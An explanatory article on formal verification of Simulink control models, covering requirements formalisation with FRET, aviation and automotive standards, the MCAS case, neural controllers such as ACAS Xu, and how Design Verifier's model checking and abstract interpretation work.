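# Formal verification in Simulink and whether it can serve as a template for verifying learned controllers

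## How a block diagram becomes safety-critical control software

Simulink, made by MathWorks, is a graphical environment in which engineers draw a system as a diagram of connected blocks and simulate how it behaves over time. Car and aircraft makers use it to design control software, the programs that manage an engine, hold an altitude or apply the brakes. Other tools can turn the same diagram into the program that runs in the vehicle. An add-on called Simulink Design Verifier can try to prove that the diagram never breaks a stated rule, which is called formal verification. A proof covers every case the model allows, not only the ones somebody tested.

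### A cruise control, step by step

A controller computes commands for a physical system, called the plant. In cruise control, the controller is a small program, the plant is the car, and the command is a throttle setting. The controller receives the car's speed as a measurement, which engineers call feedback. The controller and plant form a closed loop because each command affects the next measurement. An engineer who studies the controller alone is working in open loop.

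The program runs once per time step, say every tenth of a second. It reads the speed, computes a throttle setting and holds that setting until the next step. Suppose the driver has chosen 100 km/h and the car is doing 96, so that the error e is 4. A simple controller adds two terms, one proportional to the present error and one proportional to s, the running sum of all errors so far:

sₖ = sₖ₋₁ + eₖ

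uₖ = 2eₖ + 0.5sₖ

Here k counts time steps and u is the throttle in percent. If the sum was 50, it is now 54, and the throttle is 8 + 27 = 35 percent. A tenth of a second later the car's speed is 96.1, the error is 3.9, the sum is 57.9 and the throttle is 36.75 percent. The controller needs the sum because a car needs some throttle just to hold its speed. With the first term alone, zero error would mean zero throttle, and the car would settle somewhat below 100.

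In Simulink, this controller can be built from a few blocks. One Sum block subtracts the measured speed from the chosen speed, Gain blocks multiply by 2 and by 0.5, and further Sum blocks do the adding. Each block is a function from inputs to outputs, and the lines between blocks carry signals. A Delay block supplies the old value of the sum by outputting its input from one step earlier. MathWorks' *Simulink Models* uses the term state variable for a value that a block must save between steps. The same guide shows a cruise control model connected to a second model of the car's mechanics, so controller and plant can share one diagram. MathWorks' *Simulink Block Diagrams* explains that at each time step every block computes its outputs from its inputs, and then the simulation clock advances. Signals and states change as the simulation runs, while the gains are parameters that the engineer sets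 when building the model.

Because of the Delay block, the throttle depends on the present speed and on what has happened since the driver switched the system on. A proof therefore has to cover every value the stored sum could reach and every speed the sensor could report.

Most controllers also have modes. A cruise control, for example, may be off, on standby or active. Engineers usually draw the mode logic as a Stateflow chart, with boxes for the modes and arrows for the permitted changes. An arrow from "active" to "standby" might be labelled with the condition "brake pressed".

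### From requirement to compiled program

A requirement is a statement in ordinary language of what the system must do, such as "when the driver presses the brake, the cruise control shall command zero throttle." An engineer draws the Stateflow arrow and the blocks that implement it, and records a traceability link between the requirement and those parts of the model. These links are supposed to guarantee that the model implements every requirement and that every part of it serves a requirement.

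Next, someone rewrites the sentence as a property, a formula that a tool can check. Here the property could be "at every time step, if brake is true, then u = 0." Design Verifier looks for a counterexample, which is a sequence of inputs that makes the formula false, or a proof that none exists. A successful proof is supposed to guarantee that the property holds for all possible inputs and states of the model, according to MathWorks' *Use Simulink Design Verifier for Systematic Model Verification*. The tool also checks for faults outside the requirements, such as division by zero, integer overflow and logic that can never run.

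A code generator then translates the diagram, usually into the programming language C. The code should compute the same outputs as the model, and engineers commonly gather evidence for this by running the same tests on both and comparing the results. Finally, a compiler turns the C code into instructions for the vehicle's processor. Those instructions should do what the C code specifies, using the processor's number formats and finishing within the time step.

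If the property is true of the model, the code matches the model, and the compiled program matches the code, then the property is true of the program running in the car. This argument has two limits that no tool removes. First, a person has to judge whether the formula matches the written requirement and whether that requirement was the right one. Second, the brake property concerns only the controller in open loop. Zero throttle does not stop a car on a steep descent, so a claim about the car's speed also needs a model of the plant.

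### Why check before there is code

The usual reason for doing the proof on the diagram is that errors cost less to fix early. Stecklein, Dabney and colleagues (2004), in *Error Cost Escalation Through the Project Life Cycle*, estimated the cost of repairing a mistaken requirement in projects such as a large spacecraft or a military aircraft. Compared with a repair during the requirements phase, it cost 3–8 times as much during design, 7–16 times during manufacture, 21–78 times during integration and testing, and from 29 to more than 1,500 times once the system was in operation.

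Those figures do not generalise to all software. *Are Delayed Issues Harder to Resolve?* (Menzies, Nichols and colleagues, 2016) examined 171 software projects from 2006 to 2014 and found no consistent or substantial increase in the effort needed to fix delayed issues. It also found that nearly every citation for the rule that delay makes issues harder to fix led back to one 1981 book and its related works, and it suggests that modern tools have made late changes much easier. However, all 171 projects used the Team Software Process, a development method promoted by the employer of two of the researchers.

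Aircraft control software is probably closer to the NASA case. A late change can mean repeating hardware tests, and if the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has already approved the software, it expects an analysis of the change's impact and new verification of whatever the change affects. Early checking therefore very likely saves money in this field, though the factor of 1,500 is not a general rule. It also helps engineers fix errors, because a counterexample found on the diagram leads them to a block or arrow that somebody drew for a purpose, and the repair usually starts there.

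### The standards behind the chain

The central document for airborne software is DO-178C, which RTCA, an American aviation standards body, published in December 2011. Its European equivalent is ED-12C. The FAA's advisory circular *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017) recognises DO-178C as an acceptable means of showing compliance with the airworthiness rules, though not the only one. DO-178C sets objectives and describes activities that can meet them and the evidence that shows an applicant has done so. The number of objectives that apply depends on the software level, with A the highest, which reflects how severe the consequences of a failure would be.

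RTCA has added supplements for particular techniques, and two of them apply to Simulink. One, DO-331, covers development with models. *Model based development*, a guide from the testing-tool vendor LDRA, describes the supplement's main change as replacing high-level requirements with a specification model and low-level requirements, which are detailed enough to code from, with a design model. The diagram itself can therefore be a requirement. Simulating it can also replace some human review, but the FAA wants a detailed justification for each objective an applicant proposes to meet this way.

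DO-333 covers formal methods, which RTCA's *Formal Methods Supplement to DO-178C and DO-278A* (2011) defines as mathematically based techniques for specifying, developing and verifying software. According to *Proposed Formal Methods Supplement for RTCA DO 178C* (2011), a set of slides from that year's HCSS conference, formal analysis may replace some tests, but some testing is always needed. The formal model must also be a conservative representation of what it models, so that a proof about the model applies to the real thing. Cofer and Miller's *DO-333 Case Studies* shows applicants what such evidence looks like by applying three families of proof technique to a dual-channel flight guidance system. Applicants must use each supplement together with DO-178C.

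Car makers work to ISO 26262, and Part 6 of the standard covers software. ISO reviewed and confirmed the current edition, *Road vehicles* (2018), in 2024. The previous edition, *Road vehicles* (2011), lists these stages: software safety requirements, architecture, unit design and implementation, unit testing, integration, and verification against the safety requirements.

### A controller made of weights

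A learned controller is one whose behaviour comes from weights found in training, and here it is usually a neural network. A network consists of layers, each of which takes a list of numbers and produces another. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, write one layer as

Vᵢ = ReLU(Wᵢ Vᵢ₋₁ + Bᵢ), with ReLU(x) = max(0, x).

Vᵢ₋₁ is the list of values from the previous layer, Wᵢ is a table of weights and Bᵢ is a list of constants called biases. Each node computes a weighted sum of the previous values, adds its bias, and then applies the ReLU, which outputs the result if it is positive and zero otherwise. The last layer normally leaves out the ReLU so that its outputs can be negative.

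Katz and colleagues give an example with one input x and two hidden nodes. The first node computes ReLU(x), the second computes ReLU(−x), and the output is the first minus the second. For x = 3, the nodes hold 3 and 0, and the output is 3. For x = −3, they hold 0 and 3, and the output is −3. The network returns its input, but neither node does so alone, so a reader has to combine all the weights to see it. This method becomes unworkable with hundreds of nodes, and Katz and colleagues call manual reasoning about large networks impossible.

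Training sets the network's weights, which start out random. The training program feeds examples through the network, and a loss function combines the errors in the outputs into a single number, the loss. The program uses the gradient of the loss to find which direction to change each weight to reduce it. It then changes every weight slightly in that direction and repeats the process, often for many passes through the data. Engineers choose the data, the loss function and the number of layers, but not the individual weights.

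### ACAS Xu

The Airborne Collision Avoidance System Xu (ACAS Xu) advises an unmanned aircraft, the ownship, on how to turn to avoid another aircraft, the intruder. It issues one of five advisories: clear of conflict (no turn needed), weak left, weak right, strong left or strong right. A weak turn is 1.5 degrees per second and a strong one 3.0. The choice depends on seven quantities, which Sheikhi and Bak (2023), in *Closed-Loop ACAS Xu Neural Network Verification*, list with their units:

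| Quantity | Unit | Role in the neural version |
|---|---|---|
| Distance to the intruder (ρ) | ft | network input |
| Angle to the intruder, from the ownship's heading (θ) | rad | network input |
| Intruder's heading relative to the ownship's (ψ) | rad | network input |
| Ownship speed | ft/s | network input |
| Intruder speed | ft/s | network input |
| Time until loss of vertical separation (τ) | s | selects the network (9 values) |
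| Previous advisory | – | selects the network (5 values) |

ACAS Xu began as a lookup table of scores for every advisory in every situation on a grid. Its designers computed the scores with dynamic programming, which works backwards from possible outcomes. Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen (2018), in *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, report that the full table took hundreds of gigabytes. Older certified avionics would need something under 120 MB, and thinning the table by a factor of 180 still left 600 million numbers and over 2 GB. They trained a single large network to reproduce the scores, which needed only 2.4 MB but ran 50 times slower than the table. Replacing it with 45 small networks, one for each combination of τ and previous advisory, restored the speed.

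Most verification research uses the 45 networks that Katz and colleagues analysed. Each has five inputs, six hidden layers with 300 ReLU nodes in all, and five outputs, one score per advisory. Each network has 13,305 weights and biases, and the full set has about 600,000, which fit in less than 3 MB. These networks select the advisory with the lowest score, whereas Julian and colleagues describe a version that selects the one with the highest.

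There is some dispute about how faithfully the networks copy the table. The two best-scoring advisories in a situation often have nearly equal scores, so a small error can change the advice. Julian and colleagues used a loss function that penalises errors more heavily when they favour the wrong advisory. This raised the share of turn advisories preserved by their single large network from 72–74 percent to 90–94 percent. Over 10 million simulated encounters, the final array of small networks had slightly fewer near mid-air collisions than the table (1.451 against 1.472 per 10,000), but it reversed its turn advice somewhat more often.

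Boniol, Brunel and colleagues (2026), in *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams*, found a much poorer match between the networks and the tables. Five of the public networks agreed with the tables on 92–99 percent of the states where no turn is needed, but on only 57–70 percent of those where one is, which are the states where the advice matters most. Some of the mismatch may come from changes to the tables since the networks were trained. Boniol and colleagues used five tables of 944 MB, each with nearly 90 million states, whereas the table Julian and colleagues compressed had 120 million states in total. Boniol and colleagues also stored the winning advisories exactly, without any network, in under 3 MB per table, which weakens the original argument for using networks to save memory.

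The tables remain the reference logic, and the networks are research prototypes. They are a convenient example because they are small and public and, unlike most learned controllers, can be compared with a table. They also fit the pattern of the cruise control. In Sheikhi and Bak's setup, the network runs once a second and the aircraft holds the commanded turn until the next run. In a diagram, a Delay block would feed back the previous advisory to help select the network. MathWorks' *Verify and Deploy Airborne Collision Avoidance System (ACAS) Xu Neural Networks* places all 45 networks in a Simulink model.

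An engineer can still write requirements for a system that contains a learned controller, generate code from the diagram and compile it. But somebody drew an arrow in the cruise control diagram because of the requirement about the brake, and none of the 600,000 numbers in ACAS Xu can be traced to a requirement in that way. Which steps in the process depend on a person having designed the logic, and which would work for any function that fits inside a block?

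## Turning written requirements into checkable properties

A person has to turn a block's requirements into formulas, whether the block holds hand-drawn logic or trained weights. This takes judgement even for the cruise control's brake requirement. "When the driver presses the brake" might mean only the moment the pedal goes down, or the whole time the driver holds it there. A controller that cuts the throttle for a tenth of a second and then restores it would satisfy the first reading.

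### A restricted English with exact meanings

Researchers at NASA's Ames Research Center built the Formal Requirements Elicitation Tool (FRET) to bring such choices into the open. Engineers write each requirement in FRETish, a restricted English in which every sentence has one meaning, and FRET turns the sentence into a formula. A FRETish sentence has up to five parts besides the word "shall". Mavridou, in *Capturing and Analyzing Requirements with FRET*, explains them as answers to questions:

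- Scope: during which part of the run does the requirement apply? (If the writer leaves this out, it applies throughout.)
- Condition: what triggers it?
- Component: which part of the system must comply?
- Timing: when must the response hold, relative to the trigger?
- Response: what must be true?

A condition counts as a trigger only at the step where it changes from false to true, or if it is already true when the scope begins. Small changes of wording therefore matter a great deal, as three FRETish versions of the brake requirement show:

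| FRETish sentence | When the throttle must be zero |
|---|---|
| If brake, the cruise_control shall immediately satisfy throttle = 0 | Only at the step where the driver presses the pedal |
| The cruise_control shall always satisfy if brake then throttle = 0 | At every step while the pedal is down |
| If brake, the cruise_control shall always satisfy throttle = 0 | From the first press until the end of the run |

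The third version would disable the cruise control for the rest of the drive.

FRET writes its formulas in temporal logic, which adds operators about time to "and", "or" and "not". Mavridou, Bourbouh and colleagues, in *The Ten Lockheed Martin Cyber-Physical Challenges*, use operators that look backwards from the present step:

- Y φ ("yesterday"): φ held at the previous step. At the first step this is false, whatever φ is.
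- O φ ("once"): φ holds now or held at some earlier step.
- H φ ("historically"): φ holds now and held at every earlier step.
- φ S ψ ("since"): ψ held at some step up to now, and φ has held at every step after it.

The second brake sentence becomes H(brake ⇒ u = 0), where ⇒ means "implies". The first becomes H((brake ∧ (FTP ∨ Y ¬brake)) ⇒ u = 0). Here ∧, ∨ and ¬ mean "and", "or" and "not", and FTP is true only at the first time point. The condition to the left of ⇒ is true only at the step where the pedal goes down.

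Backward-looking formulas suit a controller that runs in steps, because a program can evaluate them as it goes. "Historically φ" is true now if φ is true now and "historically φ" was true one step ago:

Hₖ = φₖ ∧ Hₖ₋₁

"Once" works the same way with "or" in place of "and". Each operator needs one stored true-or-false value, which a Delay block can hold, so an engineer can attach the whole formula to a Simulink diagram as a few extra blocks. Mavridou, Bourbouh and colleagues automated this translation in *Bridging the Gap Between Requirements and Model Analysis* and tested it on thousands of generated runs. The tests exposed an error they had missed, despite knowing the logic well, in their definition of "once within a time limit".

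### Four versions of one requirement

Lockheed Martin Aeronautics published ten challenge problems in 2016 to test formal tools on realistic flight software. Each problem has a Simulink model and a list of requirements in plain English, with 74 requirements across the ten problems. The models range from a 45-block integrator to a 1,357-block simulation of a De Havilland Beaver aircraft with its autopilot, and one is a small neural network. Mavridou and colleagues used FRET to translate requirements into formulas, then used CoCoSim, another NASA tool, to pass the models and formulas to proof engines, chiefly Kind 2.

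In roll hold mode, the Beaver's autopilot keeps the wings tilted at a fixed angle, the roll hold reference. Under requirement AP-003c, if the aircraft is tilted by more than 30 degrees when the mode engages, the reference must be 30 degrees in the same direction. The team needed four attempts to formalise this. In the table, "steep" stands for |roll angle| > 30, and "capped" stands for reference = 30 × sign(roll angle), where the sign is 1 or −1.

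| Version | Wording | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| v1 | If steep & engagement, Autopilot shall immediately satisfy capped | Binds only when the condition first becomes true |
| v2 | Autopilot shall always satisfy (steep & engagement) ⇒ capped | Leaves "engagement" undefined |
| v3 | In roll_hold mode, Autopilot shall immediately satisfy steep ⇒ capped | Kind 2 found a counterexample |
| v4 | In roll_hold mode, Autopilot shall immediately satisfy steep ⇒ reference = previous roll angle | Kind 2 proved it |

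The team found the fault in v1 with FRET's simulator, in which a user sets the variables step by step and watches whether the requirement holds. When the condition stayed true for two steps, v1 required the response only at the first. In v2 the response had to hold at both, but the idea of "the time of engagement" was still hidden inside a variable name. The scope field in v3 made it explicit, and FRET produced this formula:

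H((roll_hold ∧ (FTP ∨ Y ¬roll_hold)) ⇒ (steep ⇒ capped))

Before Kind 2 could check the requirement, someone had to match its words to signals in the diagram, such as "roll angle" to a signal named Phi. Kind 2 found the counterexample in less than a second. It has two steps, 0.025 seconds apart. At the first step, the roll angle is 0.0 and roll hold is off. At the second, the angle is −90 degrees and roll hold is on, so the reference should be −30, but the model outputs 0.0.

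That 0.0 is the roll angle from one step earlier. Until roll hold engages, a block in the model outputs the previous roll angle, and when roll hold engages, the block freezes its current value. The team wrote v4 to match this behavior.

The proof of v4 implies a fault that needs no sudden movement. If the aircraft has been tilted steadily at 45 degrees when the pilot engages roll hold, v4, which no longer includes the limit, gives a reference of 45 degrees, but the requirement says 30. An engineer might dismiss the counterexample alone as an artefact of inputs that Kind 2 was free to choose, because no aircraft rolls 90 degrees in a fortieth of a second. Mavridou and colleagues believe that the model is incomplete or wrong. A project that kept only v4 would have a proved property and no sign of the problem.

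Another expert team, Nejati and colleagues, had earlier formalised the same English sentence as "whenever the roll angle exceeds 30, the reference is 30". This version leaves out the moment of engagement and ignores negative roll angles.

### Conflicts, gaps and empty proofs

Some faults appear only when an engineer reads two requirements together. Another of the Lockheed Martin problems, FSM, models an autopilot that takes over to avoid hazards. FSM-002 requires it to move from the state TRANSITION to STANDBY when the pilot is in control. FSM-003 requires it to move from TRANSITION to NOMINAL when the system is supported and the sensor data is good. Kind 2 proved the first and refuted the second with a one-step counterexample in which the conditions of both requirements hold and the model moves to STANDBY.

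No controller could satisfy both requirements in that situation, because the autopilot cannot enter two states at once. When the team added "and the pilot is not in control" to FSM-003, Kind 2 proved the revised requirement too. The model sensibly gave the pilot priority, but the original written requirements did not include that rule.

A realizability check can find this conflict without a model by determining whether any controller could meet every requirement for every input. Later versions of FRET include such a check, and Mavridou demonstrates it on this pair. Because these checks are hard for large sets of requirements, FRET first separates requirements that have no variables in common. In one example, this splits 12 requirements into six independent groups.

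The team formalised 69 of the 74 requirements. The five exceptions have little in common:

- TUI-004 describes an integrator's output after ten seconds of constant input, and FRETish could not then express a condition that must persist for a time.
- AP-009 fell outside what the Simulink model covered.
- EB-003 was trivial.
- EUL-005 and EB-005 were unclear, and the team could not work out what they meant even with a control engineer's help.

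So only one failure came from a limit of the language, and Mavridou lists a later operator, "persisted", for conditions of that kind. FRETish also had no way to refer to a variable's previous value, which v4 needed, so the team defined it outside FRETish. About three quarters of the formalised requirements used the simplest pattern, "the component shall always satisfy" some condition. The success rate may overstate how well the method works, since Lockheed Martin wrote these problems for formal tools and most of them concern signals with definite correct values, whereas for some controllers nobody can write the formula.

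A formula can also be true without showing anything about how the system behaves. Most of the 69 have the form H(A ⇒ B), which holds automatically if A never happens. Mavridou and colleagues checked for this and found an autopilot mode that the model could never enter, so any requirement limited to that mode would pass automatically.

### Properties and links inside Simulink

Engineers can also draw a property in Simulink. For the brake, one block compares the throttle with zero, a logic block combines the result with the brake signal, and the output goes to a Proof Objective block, which specifies the values the signal must take. Design Verifier checks the objective at every time step, so the drawing needs no "historically" operator. A Delay block replaces the "yesterday" operator. MathWorks' *Prove Model Properties* recommends keeping such blocks separate from the design, for example in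 a Verification Subsystem, which the code generator leaves out of the vehicle's software.

A Proof Assumption block limits the inputs that Design Verifier may consider. In MathWorks' *Prove System-Level Properties Using Verification Model*, a key can turn from position 0 to 1 or from 1 to 2, but not directly from 0 to 2. The example leaves this constraint switched off, and the tool reports one objective as falsified. When assumptions are on, the tool proves only that the property holds if all of them do. If two assumptions contradict each other, no input satisfies both, and MathWorks warns that this can invalidate the whole analysis.

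The Requirements Table block is closer to FRETish. Each row has a precondition and either a postcondition that must hold or an action to perform. MathWorks' *Construct Specification Models by Using Requirements Table Blocks* gives an autopilot example with a row equivalent to "if the autopilot switch is on and the heading switch is off, the mode is roll hold". Design Verifier can analyse the table by itself. According to MathWorks' *Analyze Requirements Table Blocks for Requirements Specification Problems*, it flags a set of requirements as inconsistent if they could require a value to equal two things at once, and as incomplete if some situation leaves a value unassigned. FSM-002 and FSM-003 would be inconsistent in this sense if entered as two rows that set the next state. By default the analysis treats all inputs as independent, so it can also flag combinations that never occur in the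 real system.

A traceability link establishes much less than a proof. According to MathWorks' *Track Requirement Links by Using Implementation Status*, Simulink counts a requirement as implemented if any link of the type "Implement" points to it, whatever item the link comes from. An engineer could link the brake requirement to the Gain block that multiplies by 2, and the status bar would still turn green. According to MathWorks' *Review Requirements Verification Status*, the separate "verified" status is green only if every linked test has passed and every linked proof has succeeded, and it lapses if someone edits a test after the last run. But the software does not check whether a linked test is relevant to the requirement.

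Links are most reliable for finding gaps. In MathWorks' example, 14 requirements have no implementation link, and an engineer can act on that immediately. Where a link exists, someone still has to read the requirement and the item it links to and check that they match.

### MCAS and the limits of the requirement

Proofs, tests and links all assume the requirement is correct. The Boeing 737 MAX shows what can happen when the requirement, or an assumption behind it, is wrong. The aircraft's new engines tended to push its nose up at a high angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. To counter this, Boeing added a software function, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), that moved the horizontal stabilizer on the tail to push the nose down.

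The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) describes the original design of MCAS. It became active in manual flight, with the flaps retracted, when the reading from either angle-of-attack sensor passed a threshold. Pilots could stop or reverse it with their trim switches, but if the reading stayed high, MCAS commanded nose-down movement again five seconds later. On Lion Air flight 610 in October 2018, the left sensor read about 20 degrees higher than the right, and MCAS commanded nose-down movement more than 20 times in six minutes. On Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 in March 2019, the difference was 59 degrees. The two crashes killed 346 people.

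On both flights, MCAS behaved as Boeing had designed it. A proof that "MCAS commands nose-down movement whenever the reading is above the threshold and the other conditions hold" would probably have succeeded, since the formula would refer to the sensor's reading and not to the aircraft's true angle. The FAA (2020) identified three faults in the function itself, all in the design:

- A wrong reading from a single sensor could activate it.
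- It reset each time the pilots released the trim switch, and then repeated its command.
- Each command moved the stabilizer by a fixed amount regardless of its current position, so repeated commands added up to more than the pilots could counter with the elevator, the control surface they move with the column.

Boeing's safety assessment had rated an unintended MCAS activation "major", below "hazardous" and "catastrophic". The rating determines how strict the safety requirements for the design must be. It rested on assumptions about the crew, including that pilots would readily recognise the movement and immediately counter it. Boeing tested these assumptions in a simulator by moving the stabilizer as MCAS would, but did not simulate the sensor failure behind the movement. The test pilots therefore never faced the shaking control column and the airspeed and altitude warnings that the same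 failure set off on the accident flights. The NTSB found that the accident crews did not respond as Boeing had assumed. The assumptions were consistent with FAA guidance, and Boeing used them for all its models.

In Simulink terms, the expected pilot response was a proof assumption that turned out to be false. Boeing missed the error even though it had chosen to meet the objectives of ARP4754A, an industry guideline for developing aircraft systems that is meant to catch such errors. The Joint Authorities Technical Review, a panel from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign authorities, found in *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019) that as MCAS changed during development, Boeing did not adequately review, update or validate the design assumptions, and did not consistently update the hazard assessments. The panel also found that the certification documents contained no evaluation of MCAS as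 one complete function. Boeing had first designed MCAS for high-speed turns and later extended it to low speeds. According to the NTSB, pilots did reassess the hazards in a simulator after a 2016 revision for low speeds, but the hazard rating stayed the same.

It is debatable how far the process was followed. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found that fragmented documentation made it hard to tell whether Boeing had fully shown compliance. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Original 737 Max Design Non-compliances with 14 CFR Part 25*, which is not an official finding, treats the MCAS faults as breaches of the airworthiness rules. The FAA (2022) released a compliance matrix for the MAX's stabilizer trim system that includes one relevant rule, 25.671(c). This rule requires continued safe flight after certain failures without "exceptional piloting skill or strength". The matrix can link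 the rule to evidence, but checking compliance requires an assumption about what ordinary pilots do.

The FAA's list also included a more familiar kind of fault, in which the implementation did not meet a correct requirement. A warning that the two angle-of-attack sensors disagreed was supposed to be standard on every MAX, but it worked only if the airline had chosen an optional display. A test or proof against the requirement could have exposed this fault.

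Boeing's revised MCAS uses both sensors, limits how far it can move the stabilizer, and activates only once until the measured angle returns to a low value. The last of these rules fits easily into the logic that FRET uses. If "start" marks the step where MCAS begins a command and "low" means that the measured angle is low, it reads:

H(start ⇒ Y(¬start S low))

Under this property, once MCAS has started, it may not start again until the angle has been low. A proof tool could show that the original design violates this with a short counterexample: the reading stays high, the pilot trims and releases the switch, and five seconds later MCAS starts again. But the original design called for that repetition, so no check against that design would have reported an error.

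## How Design Verifier proves or refutes a property

Design Verifier works with sets of values, and with formulas that cover many runs at once, because there are too many input sequences to try each one. The cruise control's speed signal alone is normally a 64-bit number, with about 18 billion billion possible values at each step.

Design Verifier uses two engines to prove or refute a property, according to *Does "Property Proving" feature in Simulink Design Verifier uses Theorem Proving* (2020), an answer from MathWorks' support team. Polyspace runs first and uses abstract interpretation, which computes relations between variables that hold in every run. Prover Plug-In, from Prover Technology, uses model checking, particularly k-induction, to examine the states a model can reach. It usually takes most of the analysis time. Unlike a proof assistant such as Coq, neither engine needs a person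 to guide the proof.

*Bit-Precise Conformance Testing of Simulink Model Checkers* (Ishii, Tomita and colleagues, 2026) notes that Design Verifier's detailed algorithm is not public. But researchers have built comparable tools for Simulink and published how they work, and the core of the method is standard.

### The model as three formulas

Call the list of all values that the blocks hold at one step a state, s. Filipovikj, Rodriguez-Navas and Seceleanu, in *Bounded Verification of Simulink Models*, describe a model and its property with three formulas:

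- I(s): the model can start in state s.
- T(s, s′): the model can go from s to s′ in one step.
- P(s): the property holds in s.

Ishii, Tomita and colleagues (2022), in *SMT-Based Model Checking of Industrial Simulink Models*, give a small example. The model limits its input i to the range from −1 to 1, then adds 0.9 times its own previous output. If s is the stored output, then:

I(s): s = 0

T(s, s′): s′ = 0.9s + max(−1, min(i, 1)) for some input i

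Each block contributes a piece of T, so a program can assemble the formula from the diagram. The input i is free, so one state can have many successors.

### Searching for a counterexample

Bounded model checking looks for a violation within k steps. It joins k copies of T end to end and adds the demand that P fail somewhere along the way:

I(s₀) ∧ T(s₀, s₁) ∧ … ∧ T(sₖ₋₁, sₖ) ∧ (¬P(s₀) ∨ … ∨ ¬P(sₖ))

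The tool passes this formula to a solver, a program that looks for values that make a formula true. Such tools commonly use an SMT solver, which can handle arithmetic as well as "and", "or" and "not". If the solver finds such values, the inputs among them are a counterexample. If it shows that none exist, the property cannot fail within k steps.

Suppose P is the property that the small model's output never exceeds 5. Holding the input at 1 raises the output fastest, giving 1, 1.9, 2.71, 3.44, 4.10, 4.69 and 5.22 over seven steps. The solver finds no counterexample for k = 6 but finds one for k = 7, so a search that stopped at six steps would miss the violation.

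Design Verifier has a search like this, called FindViolation. Its default limit is 20 steps, according to MathWorks' *Design Verifier Pane*, which is two seconds of driving at ten steps a second. According to MathWorks' *Prove Properties in Large Models*, finding no violation within the limit does not prove the property, because a longer counterexample may exist.

A bounded search can prove a property if the bound is long enough to reach every state the model can be in. Filipovikj and colleagues studied the Simulink models of two Volvo truck functions, a speed limiter and a brake-by-wire system, and showed that some common arrangements of blocks have such a bound. This method would work poorly for the cruise control's running sum, which can keep taking new values for a very long time.

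### Proof by k-induction

Induction can prove that a property P holds in runs of any length. Ordinary induction requires that P hold in every starting state and that whenever P holds in one state, it also holds in the next. The second condition includes states the model can never reach, so the proof can fail even if P holds in every state the model can reach.

Here is a model with two stored values. The value y never changes, and x is y delayed by one step. Both start at 0, and the property says that x is always 0:

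I: x = 0 ∧ y = 0

T: x′ = y ∧ y′ = y

P: x = 0

The property is true, but ordinary induction cannot prove it. The state x = 0, y = 1 satisfies P, and its successor has x = 1, which violates P. The model cannot reach x = 0, y = 1, but P does not mention y, so the induction step does not exclude that state.

In k-induction, the tool assumes P for k states in a row instead of one:

Base case: I(s₀) ∧ T(s₀, s₁) ∧ … ∧ T(sₖ₋₂, sₖ₋₁) ⇒ P(s₀) ∧ … ∧ P(sₖ₋₁)

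Induction step: P(s₀) ∧ T(s₀, s₁) ∧ P(s₁) ∧ … ∧ P(sₖ₋₁) ∧ T(sₖ₋₁, sₖ) ⇒ P(sₖ)

The base case is a bounded search from the starting states, while the induction step can start from any state. With k = 1, the two formulas are ordinary induction.

With k = 2, the proof succeeds. For the base case, x is 0 in the first two states. For the induction step, suppose that x is 0 in two successive states, s₀ and s₁. Since x₁ = y₀, y₀ must be 0. Since y never changes, y₁ is 0 too, and x₂ = y₁ = 0. The induction hypothesis now excludes the problematic state because that state's successor violates P.

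Each extra Delay block between y and x raises the k needed for the proof by one. For some true properties, this simple form of k-induction fails for every k. Suppose x copies y only when an input switch is on, and otherwise keeps its value. Starting from the unreachable state x = 0, y = 1, the switch can stay off for any number of steps while P holds, and then turn on, violating P. An engineer can fix this by proving the stronger property "x = 0 and y = 0", which passes ordinary induction. Miller, Whalen and Cofer (2010), in *Software Model Checking Takes Off*, found that having to write properties in a form suited to induction made such tools harder for developers to use.

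Ishii and colleagues' 2022 tool increases k gradually. It also starts by analyzing only the subsystem that contains the property, treating its inputs as unconstrained. A property proved this way holds in the whole model, because the rest of the model can only restrict those inputs. If the proof fails, the tool expands the analysis to the parent subsystem.

MathWorks confirms that Design Verifier uses k-induction, though the user chooses a strategy and a time limit, not k. For large models, MathWorks recommends trying a proof for five to ten minutes, then searching for violations within four to six steps, then running longer searches. If searches of 30 to 50 steps find nothing, it recommends returning to the proof and allowing several hours, since a very long bounded search can be harder than the unbounded proof.

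### Proof by ranges

Abstract interpretation analyzes a model without stepping through runs. It replaces the exact set of values a variable can take with an over-approximation, a simpler set that is certain to contain them all. The simplest choice is an interval for each variable.

If the stored output of the small model with the factor 0.9 lies in [−10, 10], multiplying it by 0.9 gives [−9, 9], and adding the limited input, which lies in [−1, 1], gives [−10, 10] again. The starting value 0 is in this interval, and no step leads out of it, so the output always stays there. This proves any property that follows from it, such as "the output never exceeds 12". The same method settles the example with x and y, because each step keeps both variables in [0, 0].

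Intervals don't record how signals are related, however. If a lies in [0, 100] and b is a copy of a, then a − b is always 0, but subtracting the intervals gives [−100, 100], so the analysis can neither prove that a − b = 0 nor produce a counterexample. Polyspace computes relations as well as ranges, which should help in some of these cases, but MathWorks describes the method as good for "range-like properties". The brake property relates the throttle to the state of the pedal at each step, so it seems better suited to Prover Plug-In.

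### What the verdicts mean

A proof tool is sound if it never reports a false property as proved. It is complete if, given enough time, it always finds either a proof or a counterexample. Design Verifier is not complete, and whether one can treat it as sound depends on which verdict it gives. MathWorks' *Understanding Objective Statuses* lists more than a dozen, of which these matter most for proofs:

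| Status | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Valid | The property always holds in the model |
| Valid under approximation | The analysis found the property true, but it simplified the model in a way that may affect the result |
| Falsified | A counterexample breaks the property in simulation |
| Falsified – needs simulation | The user still has to simulate the counterexample to confirm it |
| Undecided with counterexamples | A counterexample exists on paper, but the property survives when Simulink simulates it |
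| Undecided due to nonlinearities | Arithmetic earlier in the model was too hard for the analysis |
| Undecided due to stubbing | A block that the tool does not support affects the property |
| Undecided | No conclusion, for example because time ran out |

According to MathWorks, a condition that is "valid under approximation" will "almost always" hold, so an engineer who needs a guarantee for every input cannot treat this result as a proof.

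This status usually results from how Design Verifier handles arithmetic. Computers store most decimal fractions inexactly and round after each operation. MathWorks' *Approximations During Model Analysis* explains that Design Verifier sometimes replaces these floating-point numbers with exact fractions, which means it ignores rounding and the largest and smallest values the number format can hold.

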